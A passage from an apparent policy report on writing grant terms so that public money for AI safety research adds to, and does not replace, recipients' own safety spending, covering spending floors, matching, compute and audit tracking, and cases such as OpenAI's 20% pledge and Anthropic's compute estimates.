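An official with the legal power to set conditions on a recipient's own budget can choose from five commonly used kinds of term, and can combine them in one agreement. A grant to a large company will probably need at least two, because the terms that control the grant money mostly don't control the company's own money.

| Term | Stops diversion? | Stops displacement? | Cost to run | Usual way it fails |
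|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rules that trace the grant | Mostly | No | Low for recipients with grant accounts | The grant pays for work the recipient had already budgeted for |
| Supplement-not-supplant rule | No | Yes, if someone can establish what the recipient would have spent | High, because the parties argue about a hypothetical | Nobody can prove a breach |
| Maintenance of effort | No | Yes, up to the baseline | Moderate to high, because it needs accounts of all safety spending | The recipient outgrows the baseline |
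| Matching | A little, because the recipient's money is also at stake | Only if the match is new money | Moderate | The recipient counts existing spending as its share |
| Separate entity or accounts | Mostly | No | High for a new entity, lower for accounts | The parent company cuts its own safety work |

### Cost rules that trace the grant

American federal grants take their cost rules from the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR Part 200). According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies include its cost principles in their agreements as general terms. Under the revision that took effect in October 2024, a recipient can charge only allowable costs to a grant. An allowable cost must be necessary and reasonable for the funded work, adequately documented, and not also charged to another federal award. It must also be allocable, which means that the grant pays in proportion to the benefit the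 funded work receives.

Suppose a laboratory rents a cluster for $1m, uses 60% of the hours for funded deception tests and uses the rest to train a coding model. It can charge the grant $600,000. If two projects are so closely connected that working out each one's share would take undue effort, the laboratory may divide the cost on any reasonable basis that it documents. This suits AI research, where one dataset or piece of testing software often serves several projects, but it also lets a recipient charge somewhat more of its shared costs to the grant.

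These rules may not apply to a company. The Uniform Guidance allows agencies to apply its cost principles to for-profit recipients but doesn't require it. The Department of Energy, for example, uses the cost principles for federal procurement contracts instead. The Guidance's audit requirements don't automatically cover companies either, so an agency that funds one should write both the cost rules and an audit requirement into the agreement.

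Cost rules deal with diversion fairly well, and universities already keep the accounts needed to apply them. But the rules don't prevent displacement, because a cost can be necessary, reasonable and allocable even if the recipient had set aside its own money for it.

### Supplement-not-supplant rules

A supplement-not-supplant rule forbids a recipient from replacing its own spending with grant money. Title I, the American programme for disadvantaged pupils, has had such a rule since the 1960s. The current wording, which appears in the Arizona Department of Education's *Welcome to Supplement, not Supplant*, allows districts to use the grant only to add to what state, local and other non-federal sources would have paid without it.

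If an official could enforce such a rule perfectly, she would need no other safeguard against displacement. The hypothetical company, which spends $200m a year of its own on safety research, would have to keep spending whatever it would have spent without the grant. The whole $50m grant would then pay for additional research, however fast the company's budget was growing. But it is difficult to prove what the company would have spent without the grant.

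Kentucky lost a case in which it was unusually easy to prove that a grant had replaced state and local funding. In the 1974 fiscal year, some of its school districts used Title I money for "readiness classes", which disadvantaged children attended instead of ordinary first and second grade. Education Week (1985) reported that auditors objected to the classes in 50 districts. Title I was paying for nearly all of these children's basic education. Kentucky replied that the grant had not replaced anything, because state and local funding had not fallen in any of the districts, schools or grades involved.

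The Supreme Court rejected this argument in Bennett v. Kentucky Department of Education (1985). The rule protected state and local spending on the pupils in the programme, and that spending had almost disappeared. Suppose a school spends $100,000 of local money on 100 first-graders, or $1,000 each. If it moves 20 of them into a class that Title I pays for and keeps its local first-grade budget the same, it has $1,250 for each of the other 80. The federal money has in effect paid for better classes for children outside the programme.

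The Court held that Kentucky had misused the money, and that neither good faith nor substantial compliance excused the misuse. The Education Department had already reduced its demand to $338,034 to allow for the benefit that pupils presumably got from smaller classes. The Court declined, however, to hold that the department could enforce any reasonable interpretation it adopted later. Kentucky lost because its classes clearly broke the existing rule, and the Court acknowledged that other cases might be harder.

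It would usually be harder to tell whether an AI grant has replaced the recipient's own spending. Without the readiness classes, the children would have attended ordinary ones at state and local expense, but a company that doesn't get a grant to study deception may not study it at all. The agreement can make this easier with presumptions, as federal auditors did for schools. It could presume that the grant has replaced the company's own money if the grant pays for a test that the law already requires, or for a project that the company funded the year before. The company could rebut the presumption, for example with minutes showing that it had cancelled the project before it heard of the grant.

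The agreement must also specify the level at which the rule applies, which was the central dispute in Kentucky. Suppose the company spends $30m of its own on interpretability, receives $50m for the same field and moves its $30m to research on monitoring. It no longer spends its own money on interpretability, but its own spending on safety hasn't fallen. An official who wants more safety research of any kind can allow this. If she chose interpretability because companies neglect it, she should protect the company's own spending on that field.

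In the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, Congress changed how school districts show that they comply. A district must now show that its method for distributing state and local money gives every Title I school as much as the school would get outside the programme. It no longer has to show that each cost or service is supplemental. The South Carolina Department of Education's *supplement not supplant* reproduces federal guidance on how much freedom districts have in designing the distribution method. The Kentucky Department of Education's *Title I, Part A Supplement Not Supplant Information* (2025) explains to the state's districts that the aim is still to add to state and local funds, not replace them.

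A funder could similarly ask a laboratory to write a rule for dividing its own money and compute among teams without regard to which have grants. An auditor could check this fairly cheaply by comparing teams that have grants with teams that don't. The rule would work best at a university or large institute. In a company, executives may set budgets one team at a time, and they could cut every safety team's budget equally without breaking the rule.

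### Maintenance of effort

A maintenance-of-effort term requires the recipient to keep its own spending at or above a set figure, so enforcement doesn't depend on what the recipient would have spent otherwise. Title I also has a term of this kind, under which a district can lose part of its grant if state and local spending falls below 90% of the previous year's level.

The effect follows from the earlier formula for additional research. G is still the grant, S is what the recipient would have spent on safety without it, and m is the share of any free extra money that it would put into safety. If F is the floor on the recipient's own safety spending, its total safety spending must be at least F + G. This gives:

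**additional safety research = max(mG, G − (S − F))**

The recipient can cut its own spending by S − F without breaking the agreement. With no floor, F is zero and the formula is the same as before, so the invented company's $50m grant adds only $5m. A floor of $200m leaves the company nothing to cut, so all $50m is additional.

Enforcing a floor on the company's own safety spending costs more than tracing the grant, because someone has to check the company's entire safety budget, including staff time. The official also needs to allow for honest reductions. American special education law, which has a similar floor, lets a district spend less when highly paid staff leave voluntarily or when it finishes paying for a costly long-term purchase. The company's safety spending could fall for either reason.

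A fixed floor works only while the company would otherwise have spent about that much. Suppose the company's research budget was going to double from $2bn to $4bn, and its safety budget with it, from $200m to $400m. The company can now use the grant to replace $45m of its own safety spending, as it would have done with no floor, and still be $155m above the $200m minimum.

| Term | Additional research if own safety budget would have stayed at $200m | Additional research if it would have doubled to $400m |
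|---|---|---|
| Use restriction only | $5m | $5m |
| Floor of $200m | $50m | $5m |
| Floor of 10% of own research spending | $50m | $50m |

A floor set at 10% of the company's own research spending rises to $400m when that spending reaches $4bn, which restores the full $50m. The fixed floor loses all its effect well before the budget doubles, once S exceeds F + (1 − m)G. That threshold is $245m here, so growth of less than a quarter is enough.

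### Floors for companies that grow quickly

A fixed floor could soon become useless if a recipient's spending grows as fast as Anthropic's. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to figures that Gan takes from the company's registration statement, which companies file before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) also reports this 300% rise. An amended filing put the increase for the first nine months of 2026 at 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

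If the invented company's safety budget grew fourfold in a year at a steady rate, the budget would pass $245m in less than eight weeks. Using last year's spending as the baseline would help little. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If it had promised to match its 2025 total in 2026, it would have kept the promise by the end of June.

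A fixed spending floor can come to require much less than a percentage would. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion of compute in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has not published a comparable series for safety alone, but it estimated a safety share of 6% for one week in July 2026. Applying that share to both periods gives $72 million and $356 million. A floor fixed at $72 million would have allowed the company to cut four fifths of its safety compute a year later.

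The official also has to decide which figure the floor should be a percentage of. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% and its revenue by about 1,200%, according to Financial Express. With the same growth at the invented company, a $200m floor would have risen to about $540m if tied to headcount, roughly $860m if tied to compute spending, and $2.6 billion if tied to revenue. Research spending is probably the best choice, because it includes the capability research that competes with safety research for money. It also rises and falls with what the company can afford to spend on research, whereas revenue may not.

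A percentage is also safer than a dollar figure when prices change. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute that cost significantly more than the capacity it gets under multi-year contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). A company paying such prices could meet a dollar floor with fewer computing hours than the funder expected. A floor in GPU-hours is also flawed because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, and the value of an hour differs between them.

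The company can still weaken a percentage requirement by shrinking the total it applies to. It might book a training run as product development, or move researchers to a subsidiary that the agreement doesn't cover. The definition of research spending therefore needs as much care as the definition of safety research. A company may also lack the accounts needed to apply a percentage. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so a floor on safety's share of compute would require it to keep records that it doesn't currently use for planning.

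A percentage floor can also require more than the funder intended. Suppose the company's research spending doubles to $4bn, but it would otherwise have raised its safety budget only to $320m, or 8%. A 10% floor requires $400m, so the company would have to spend another $80m of its own to receive $50m. The grant would add $130m of safety research if the company agreed, but it would more likely refuse.

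Instead of a percentage, the agency could set a new dollar figure every year. American agencies often fund a long project one year at a time, amending the agreement for each later year, and the parties can change other terms in the same amendment. Each year's figure would be easy to understand and enforce. But the company would have to agree to each new figure, and at Anthropic's rate of growth it would be out of date within a few months.

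### Matching

Under a matching term, the funder pays a set share of the cost and the recipient pays the rest. Whether this increases total spending depends on where the recipient's share comes from. If the company has to match its $50m grant dollar for dollar, it can count $50m of the $200m it already spends, and the grant still adds only $5m. The Uniform Guidance doesn't prevent this. It requires a recipient's contribution to be verifiable, necessary for the project and not already pledged to another federal award, but the money doesn't have to be new.

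The funder can instead match only the spending above a baseline. Suppose it pays half of every safety dollar above $200m, up to $50m. To collect the full amount, the company has to raise total safety spending to $300m, including $50m more of its own. If it raises the total by only $20m, the funder pays $10m. A company that doesn't want to do more safety research therefore costs the public very little, which is an advantage over a lump-sum grant. But this term goes out of date just as a fixed floor does. A company that was already going to spend $400m could collect the full $50m without doing anything extra, and the gain would fall back to about $5m.

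Companies may also offer to contribute in kind, which makes the value of the match uncertain. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware. At that ratio, model access with a list price of $50m would cost about $7m to provide. A company short of compute could argue that providing this access means giving up a $50m sale. That may be true, but the extra cost to its budget is still much closer to $7m. An agreement should specify whether such contributions are valued at cost or list price.

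Matching also excludes the wrong recipients. The invented institute has a total budget of $3m a year, so it could not match a $10m grant that would have added $8m of safety research. The cash-rich company could match it easily. An official who uses matching should therefore base each recipient's share on what it can afford, and ask for nothing from a university group that has no money of its own for the project.

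### Separate entities and accounts

European state-aid law has the most developed rules for separating public money from commercial work. Many research bodies do both independent research and paid work for companies. Under the European Commission's 2022 framework for state aid to research, public funding for the independent research is not state aid if the body clearly separates the costs, funding and revenues of the two activities. Its annual accounts can serve as evidence of this separation. A body may use up to 20% of its annual capacity commercially if that use is closely tied to its main work.

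Separate accounts make diversion easier to detect, because an auditor can see if the grant has paid for a commercial project. A separate legal entity with its own staff, contracts and bank account is a stronger form of separation, but it is expensive to set up, and the agreement has to control the prices that the parent charges. If the parent rents compute to its safety subsidiary at a large profit, part of the grant becomes the parent's income. The Uniform Guidance addresses a similar problem by limiting rent between related organisations to roughly the cost of owning the property.

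Neither arrangement stops the parent from spending less. Suppose the parent moves all its safety researchers into a non-profit, which receives the $50m grant, and cuts its own contribution from $200m to $155m. The non-profit's accounts would show every dollar going to safety research, but the parent would still have $45m more for capability research. The funder can prevent this only if the parent also signs the agreement and promises a minimum contribution.

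The same term is needed for a parent company with a public mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with the responsible development of AI. That duty doesn't commit it to any particular amount of safety research.

Another rule worth copying from the European framework bars a company with decisive influence over a research organisation from getting preferential access to that organisation's results. If the parent can't use the non-profit's findings before its rivals, it has less reason to steer the grant towards work that mainly improves its own models. But the researchers may need the parent's newest models for their experiments, and the parent may be reluctant to give a separate organisation full access to them.

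### Baselines changed before the award

Any term that relies on past spending gives applicants a reason to change the figures before they sign. Suppose the invented company learns that a programme is coming and postpones $40m of safety hiring. It reports $160m instead of $200m, and the official sets the floor at $160m. If the company then returns to its original plan, the $50m grant adds only $10m of safety research. Setting the floor as a percentage of research spending doesn't solve this. The reported share would be 8%, so when research spending reached $4bn, the floor would be $320m against a planned $400m, and the grant would again add only $5m.

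Other applicants may want the baseline to look high, especially if the funder favours companies that seem committed to safety. Suppose $30m of the reported $200m pays for staff who handle abusive customers. That cost might grow to $90m as the company gains customers. The company could then cut its research from $170m to $110m and still report $200m. It wouldn't have to misreport anything during the grant, because the funder accepted the category at the start.

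The research tax credit that Congress introduced in 1981 had a different problem because it reduced a company's later credits when the company increased its research. The credit rewarded spending above a company's average for the previous three years, so each extra dollar raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three. In 1989 Congress changed the baseline for established companies. The new formula multiplied a company's recent sales by the share of sales it had spent on research in the mid-1980s, so later research no longer raised that share. A spending floor that always equals last year's safety budget would have the same fault as the original credit, because a company would hesitate to expand its safety team if it could never shrink it again.

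An official can avoid most of this by calculating the percentage once, from a period that ended before the government announced the programme, and keeping it for the whole grant. Four quarters are probably enough for a fast-growing company, since older figures come from a very different business. She should use the same list of activities for the baseline and for later years, and recalculate the baseline if the list changes. She can also ask for the budget the board approved before the announcement, which would show any hiring the company has since postponed.

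### Recipients that refuse strict terms

A company may decline a grant with a spending floor. Without the floor, a $50 million grant leaves it $45 million to use as it likes. With the floor, it has to spend the full amount on additional safety research and open its budget to an auditor. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to figures in CNN Chile, so a company like that can easily do without the grant.

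If the ministry loses such a recipient, the public loses only the $5m of safety research that the grant would have added on weak terms. The ministry could instead split the same $50m equally among five institutes like the invented one and add $40m of safety research. The institutes may not be able to replace the company if the research depends on access to its unreleased models. In that case the official could buy the access under a procurement contract, without having to control the rest of the company's budget.

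A refusal also doesn't prove that the company was planning to cut safety research. Its managers may not want to disclose their budget, or may be unable to predict it three years ahead. Acceptance doesn't prove much either, because the company most willing to sign a fixed floor of $200m is one that already plans to spend $400m, and the floor wouldn't change its spending. An official should therefore be suspicious if a fast-growing company accepts a dollar figure without argument.

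For small recipients, a floor may do more harm than good. The invented institute could move only $2m of its own safety spending, so a floor could add at most $2m to the $8m its grant already buys. If a donor left, the institute could breach the agreement through no fault of its own. The official could leave the floor out for recipients below a certain size, or apply it only to decisions the institute controls.

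### A model clause

For a large company, the agreement could combine a use restriction with a floor that is either a percentage or a dollar figure, whichever is higher. The percentage keeps up with growth, and the dollar figure protects safety research if the company reclassifies some of its other research. With the invented company's figures, the clause might read:

> 1. You may spend this grant only on the activities in List A.
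> 2. In each year of the grant, your group must also spend its own money on the safety research in List B. The minimum is 10% of the group's own research spending for that year or $200m, whichever is higher.
> 3. Research spending means all staff and compute costs of developing, training and testing AI models, whichever company or department in the group pays them. It does not include the cost of serving customers.
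> 4. This grant and other public money do not count towards any figure in paragraph 2. Compute counts at what it cost you, not at the price you charge customers.
> 5. We calculated the 10% from your spending in the four quarters before we announced this programme, using List B. If we agree to change the list, we will recalculate the percentage for the same four quarters.
> 6. If you expect to miss the minimum, you must tell us at once. We may lower it in writing if your total research spending has fallen or if the cause is outside your control.
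> 7. If you miss the minimum without our agreement, you must repay the shortfall, up to the amount of the grant.
> 8. Your parent company must sign this agreement and is bound by paragraphs 2 to 7.

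## Tracking the use of funded compute

The first paragraph of the model clause lets a recipient spend the grant only on the activities in List A. An official can check this more easily for compute than for most other costs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, whereas people can readily share data, algorithms and trained models. Large AI jobs need many specialised chips, and whoever runs the chips normally records who used them and for how long. It is much harder to tell from these records whether the user was doing safety research.

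### Who holds the usage records

A funder can reimburse the recipient's computing bills, or give the recipient cloud credits or time on a public supercomputer such as Isambard.

| | Who holds the detailed records | What the funder sees without asking | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursed bills | The recipient, and its cloud provider if it rents | Invoices | The recipient supplies most of the evidence about itself |
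| Cloud credits | The cloud provider | How much credit is left | The provider owes confidentiality to its customer |
| Public machine | The machine's operator | Whatever the operator reports, which can include every job | A company may not want its newest models there |

Reimbursement gives the funder the least information. An invoice may show that a laboratory rented 10,000 GPU-hours in March without showing which team used them. If the laboratory owns its chips, there may be no outside invoice, only an internal charge that the laboratory calculates itself. The only job records are then in its own scheduler, the software that decides which job runs next. DSIT can send in auditors for up to seven years after a grant ends, but they can't examine job logs that the recipient deleted after six months. An agreement that reimburses compute should therefore specify which logs the recipient has to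 keep and for how long.

With cloud credits, the provider records machines and hours for billing, and it has no stake in how the research is classified. But a ministry that pays for the credits doesn't automatically get to see these records, so the recipient should consent to their release in the grant agreement, and the provider should agree to send a monthly report. With API credits, the company that runs the model may also hold the recipient's prompts and the model's answers, which would reveal far more about the purpose of the work than a count of GPU-hours. The prompts and answers may also contain unpublished ideas, and the company may be a competitor of the recipient.

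A public machine gives the funder the best protection against diversion, because the operator runs the scheduler and the recipient can't edit its logs. It suits a university group that has no cluster of its own. But a frontier company may refuse to copy an unreleased model to a machine it doesn't control, and research on older models may be less useful. If the company accepts, its time on the public machine frees its own hardware for other work, just as donated cloud credits would.

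### Monitoring a project step by step

Monitoring starts with a separate compute account for the grant, which only named people can use. Without one, the recipient has to estimate the safety team's share of a shared bill, and that estimate is hard to check.

The operator then logs every job charged to the account, with its user, the number and type of chips, and its start and end times. A job that runs for 12 hours on 64 chips uses 768 GPU-hours. The official can add up the jobs' GPU-hours and compare the total with the bill or the credits spent. If the bill is for 100,000 GPU-hours and the jobs add up to 80,000, the other 20,000 may come from jobs that nobody logged or from chips that the laboratory reserved but left idle, which is wasteful but isn't diversion.

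The user named in a compute log may now be an AI agent rather than a person. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A grant account should link every agent to a member of staff who can explain what it was doing. Soni also reports that Anthropic screens each action before an agent carries it out, and made more than a billion such decisions that month. A large company that can do this can presumably also record which grant each job belongs to without an unreasonable burden.

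The user next declares each job's purpose by choosing an activity from List A and adding a sentence of explanation, such as "fine-tune model 3 to hide its goal, for deception test B". Users should do this when they submit the job, because if they label thousands of jobs at the end of the quarter, they will have forgotten many of them and will be tempted to put everything under the grant. A declaration gives the auditor a specific claim to check and makes it harder to explain away an out-of-scope job as a misunderstanding, though it doesn't prove anything by itself.

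An auditor checks a sample of the declarations by looking at the code, the data and the results, and by talking to the researcher. She also compares the project's total compute with what it produced. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers the model learns) for each token, or piece of text, in its training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens:

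**6 × 8 billion × 10 billion = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations**

A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 333 hours to train such a model. If the laboratory reports training one and the logs record 3,000 GPU-hours, the auditor should ask about the rest. The explanation is often innocent, because researchers try many settings and some runs fail. The comparison can catch a tenfold discrepancy but not a 5% one. The comparison is easier if the agreement requires the recipient to publish its results, as the AI Futures Project's rule would.

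### What a provider can tell about a job

A cloud provider's billing records show the scale of a job. Gan, citing a 2024 study by Heim and colleagues, says providers can also see whether a job is training a model or running a finished one (inference). In a large training run, many chips typically work on one task for days and constantly exchange data. When a company serves users, its chips handle many separate requests, and the load rises and falls with demand. A provider can often distinguish these patterns without reading the company's code.

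Distinguishing training from inference is useful if a recipient has promised not to serve customers on funded chips, or not to train a model above a certain size. It doesn't separate safety research from capability research, because both involve training and inference. A team that trains a model to deceive its users in order to study deception uses chips in much the same way as a team that trains a model to write code. Dangerous-capability evaluations and tests of a new product both look like inference. The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear, because developers now train many models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts, and generating those attempts is inference.

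Compute verification, which aims to prove what happened on a set of chips, could give an auditor stronger evidence than ordinary logs. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of its training data and settings, and an inspector could use it to rerun parts of the training and check that they reproduce the snapshots. This would make it hard for a developer to misreport how it had trained a large model. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues surveyed ways to verify international agreements on AI. They proposed combining security features in the chips and separate monitoring devices with evidence from people, such as whistleblowers, but cautioned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested.

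These proposals mainly concern rules for very large amounts of compute, while a safety project may consist of thousands of small experiments. They also don't establish why a laboratory ran a computation. For example, proof that a laboratory gave a model extra training on AI research tasks wouldn't show whether it was checking for hidden ability or building a better research assistant. The inspector would have to find out what happened to the model afterwards, and she couldn't learn that from the funded project's chip records if the laboratory then used the model on its own machines.

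More intrusive monitoring can also expose trade secrets and personal data. Sastry and colleagues list both among the risks of compute governance. They suggest monitoring that protects privacy, and recommend excluding small-scale compute from regulation. A funder can reasonably ask for more than a regulator would, because the recipient has agreed to the terms and the monitoring covers only the grant account. But the funder doesn't need a copy of the recipient's code, because an independent auditor can read it on the recipient's premises and report only whether each job was within scope.

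### Choosing which jobs to audit

Suppose a laboratory used 100,000 funded GPU-hours in 2,000 jobs, and used 5,000 of those hours, or 5%, for work outside List A. The auditor has time to examine about 60 jobs. If the out-of-scope work was one large training run and she is equally likely to select any job, she has only a 3% chance of picking it.

She will do much better if she selects jobs in proportion to their GPU-hours. She can number the hours from 1 to 100,000, draw 60 at random, and examine the job that was running in each. Financial auditors use a similar method with dollars, so that large payments are more likely to be selected. Each draw now has a 5% chance of landing on out-of-scope work, whether that work was one long job or a thousand short ones.

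The chance that she detects the problem depends on three quantities:

- p is the share of GPU-hours that is out of scope.
- q is the chance that she recognises an out-of-scope job when she examines it.
- n is the number of draws.

Each draw exposes the problem with probability pq, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − pq)ⁿ. This gives:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ**

With p at 5% and 60 draws, the sample includes at least one out-of-scope job about 95% of the time. If the auditor recognises only half of these jobs, she detects the problem about 78% of the time. To get back to 95% she would need twice as many draws:

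| Share of GPU-hours out of scope | Draws needed if she recognises every such job | Draws needed if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The number of draws an auditor needs hardly depends on the project's size, and is about the same for a million GPU-hours as for a hundred thousand. Auditing a small project therefore costs more in proportion to the grant, so a funder may prefer to audit only some small projects, chosen at random.

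The 78% figure is correct only if the auditor has an independent chance of recognising the problem with each draw. The true chance is lower if all the out-of-scope work is of one kind, because an auditor who mistakes one product test for a safety evaluation will probably make the same mistake with the next 20. In the worst case, she recognises either all of the out-of-scope jobs or none of them. The chance of detection is then half of 95%, or about 48%, and no number of extra draws can raise it above 50%. A second auditor who knows the field, or a clearer List A, would help more than extra draws.

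If an auditor checks 60 randomly drawn hours of compute and finds no out-of-scope jobs, such jobs could still have used up to about 5% of the total hours, at 95% confidence. This assumes she would have recognised any out-of-scope job. If she would have recognised only half of them, and her errors are independent, the limit is nearer 10%.

She may also object to permitted jobs by mistake. If she does this for 2% of the permitted jobs she examines, 60 draws from a project with no out-of-scope work would still give her about a 70% chance of objecting to at least one. The researcher should therefore be able to explain any job she questions, and someone else should review the case before the funder treats it as a breach.

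### Bitcoin mining on funded supercomputers

Diversion is easiest to prove when the work plainly has nothing to do with research. In March 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported to Congress that a researcher had mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. The researcher had used about $150,000 worth of computing time to make bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

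He said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised the tests. The universities ended his access, and the NSF suspended him from federal funding across the government. The operators held the records, and it was easy to tell whether the use counted as research, so q in the formula was close to 1.

An AI laboratory that diverts a safety grant will usually have a more plausible explanation. If it used the compute time to train a coding model, it could say that it needed a capable model for its next safety test, and this might be true. The auditor would have to compare the explanation with what the researchers declared when they submitted the jobs. The public loss in this case was at least 15 times what the diverted compute was worth to the person who took it, so the value to the taker can be a poor guide to the loss.

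### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A laboratory can promise compute for safety without giving outsiders a way to check whether it has delivered. Gan notes that in July 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do the work.

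Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Fortune's reporting also suggested that no one had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%.

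The pledge's wording allowed for very different amounts of compute. Suppose a developer can use 100 units of compute a year when it makes the pledge, and its capacity doubles every year. Over four years it will use 1,500 units. If the pledge means 20 units in total, safety gets 1.3% of that. If it means 20 units every year, safety gets 80 units, or 5.3%. A reader who remembers only "20%" might expect 300 units. The pledge also didn't commit OpenAI to a yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have provided most of the compute near the end of the four years.

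It is therefore hard for outsiders to prove that OpenAI broke its promise in ten months, although the people meant to use the compute evidently thought they weren't getting it. OpenAI could also have argued that alignment work in other teams counted. Whether that work counted would depend on whether OpenAI had pledged the compute to a team or to a kind of research.

The pledge was voluntary, so no funder could demand the records. A grant agreement can avoid the same ambiguity by stating the number of GPU-hours due each quarter, the chip type and the receiving account. The team meant to receive the compute should also have a direct contact at the funder, because they will notice a shortage before it appears in any annual report.

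### Anthropic's single pool and its 6% estimate

Anthropic's statements about its compute show that this leading developer's accounts fall far short of what an audit of its total safety research would need. In its registration statement, which Gan quotes, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". Paying customers, Anthropic's own staff and its model development teams all draw on this pool, which the company assesses as a whole rather than by workload. Tom's Hardware adds that the company doesn't disclose how it decides to divide compute among training, research and serving customers.

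Running compute this way makes business sense. According to the same filing, customers have consistently wanted more compute than Anthropic had available. If it reserved a fixed block for each team, some chips would sit idle while other teams waited. But a company like this may not have a separate safety cluster, so an official who funds its safety research can't just ask for that cluster's records.

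Anthropic can produce a breakdown of its compute when it tries, as it did in September 2026 when it published a safety share of 6%. But the estimate covers only one week and relies on labels that Gan describes as best-effort. Soni reports that Anthropic considered the figure conservative because it classified compute as capability compute when the work advanced safety and capability equally.

A company's reported safety share can depend heavily on how it counts mixed work. Suppose 6% of its research compute is clearly for safety, 10% serves safety and capability equally, and 84% is clearly for capability. The company would report 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if it split the mixed work evenly, and 16% if it counted all of it as safety. It could raise its reported share by ten percentage points just by changing the rule. An official who compares two companies, or the same company in two years,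 has to make sure both figures follow the same rule.

News reports disagreed about what the 12% figure that Anthropic published alongside the 6% meant. Soni took it to be the share of compute for AI-run research that went to safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, similarly gave a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research, but described the work as safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety research. EconoTimes took 12% to be the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. A grant report should state the numerator and denominator of every percentage, for example "GPU-hours on List B activities divided by all research GPU-hours", so that readers don't mistake one share for another.

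One week may also be unusual. The safety share will fall if the company starts a large training run, even if the safety team uses as many chips as before, and will rise if the company has just finished one and is testing the model before release. An official who relies on samples should ask for several weeks, chosen at random by someone outside the company after the weeks have ended. Staff should label their jobs all year, so that they can't treat the sampled weeks differently.

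Anthropic has offered outsiders more access than this. It said in the post introducing its measurements that it planned to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the compute split. If they can examine the labels on individual jobs, they could bring a best-effort estimate closer to an audited one. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 is less useful for tracking compute. As Gan describes it, independent auditors will assess the companies' controls over their models, but the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

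### Why perfect logs still miss displacement

If a laboratory moves deception tests it had already planned onto the funded compute, the grant account will look exactly as it would if the tests were new. This is true even if the funded compute has its own account, every job is labeled accurately, and the auditor never makes a mistake.

Better monitoring of the funded project can't solve this, because the change happened outside it. To enforce a minimum level of the recipient's own safety research, the official needs records of the whole pool. The company's financial accounts can be a rough starting point. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that serving paying customers took up at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The remainder in 2026, at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. The accounts don't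 show how that remainder was split between safety and capability.

Labels on every research job would provide this division, but they would have to be very accurate to reveal the effect of one grant. Tom's Hardware's estimate of at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in six months is about $11.9 billion a year. Suppose a developer of that size spends 6% of its own research compute on safety. If it receives $50m of compute for safety and moves $45m of its own safety compute to capability research, that share falls to about 5.6%. Classifying mixed work slightly differently, or choosing a different week, could easily change the share by as much, so the official could detect the displacement only with consistent labels for the whole year.

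The official still can't establish the baseline from records of the whole pool, but she could at least use them to check whether the company had met a floor written into the agreement. She can't do that from even complete logs of the funded project.

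## Tracking staff time and total safety spending

Compute records reveal little about research that needs many people and few chips. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of a laboratory's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without using as much computing power as training a frontier model. An official therefore has to track staff time as well, which is not logged automatically.

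### How funders check paid time

The US government's online code of regulations, the eCFR, currently requires grant recipients to base salary charges on records that accurately reflect the work performed. The records must cover everything the employer pays the person to do, including work that the grant doesn't fund. The shares of a person's time can't add up to more than 100%, so a researcher who charges 60% of her time to one grant can't charge 50% to another.

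American universities have traditionally used effort reports to track staff time. The payroll office first charges salaries to grants according to the budget. At the end of the term, each researcher receives a form showing the percentage of her salary charged to each grant, and she signs or corrects it. She may have to rely on her memory of work she did four months earlier. The percentages are shares of her total work, so 30 hours of a 60-hour week and 20 hours of a 40-hour week both count as 50%.

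Grants from Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, rely on more frequent records. Unless the recipient has another reliable system, each person and their supervisor sign a monthly declaration of the days that person worked on the project. A full-time worker can charge at most 215 days a year. The declaration is made sooner after the work than an American effort report, but it covers only the funded work.

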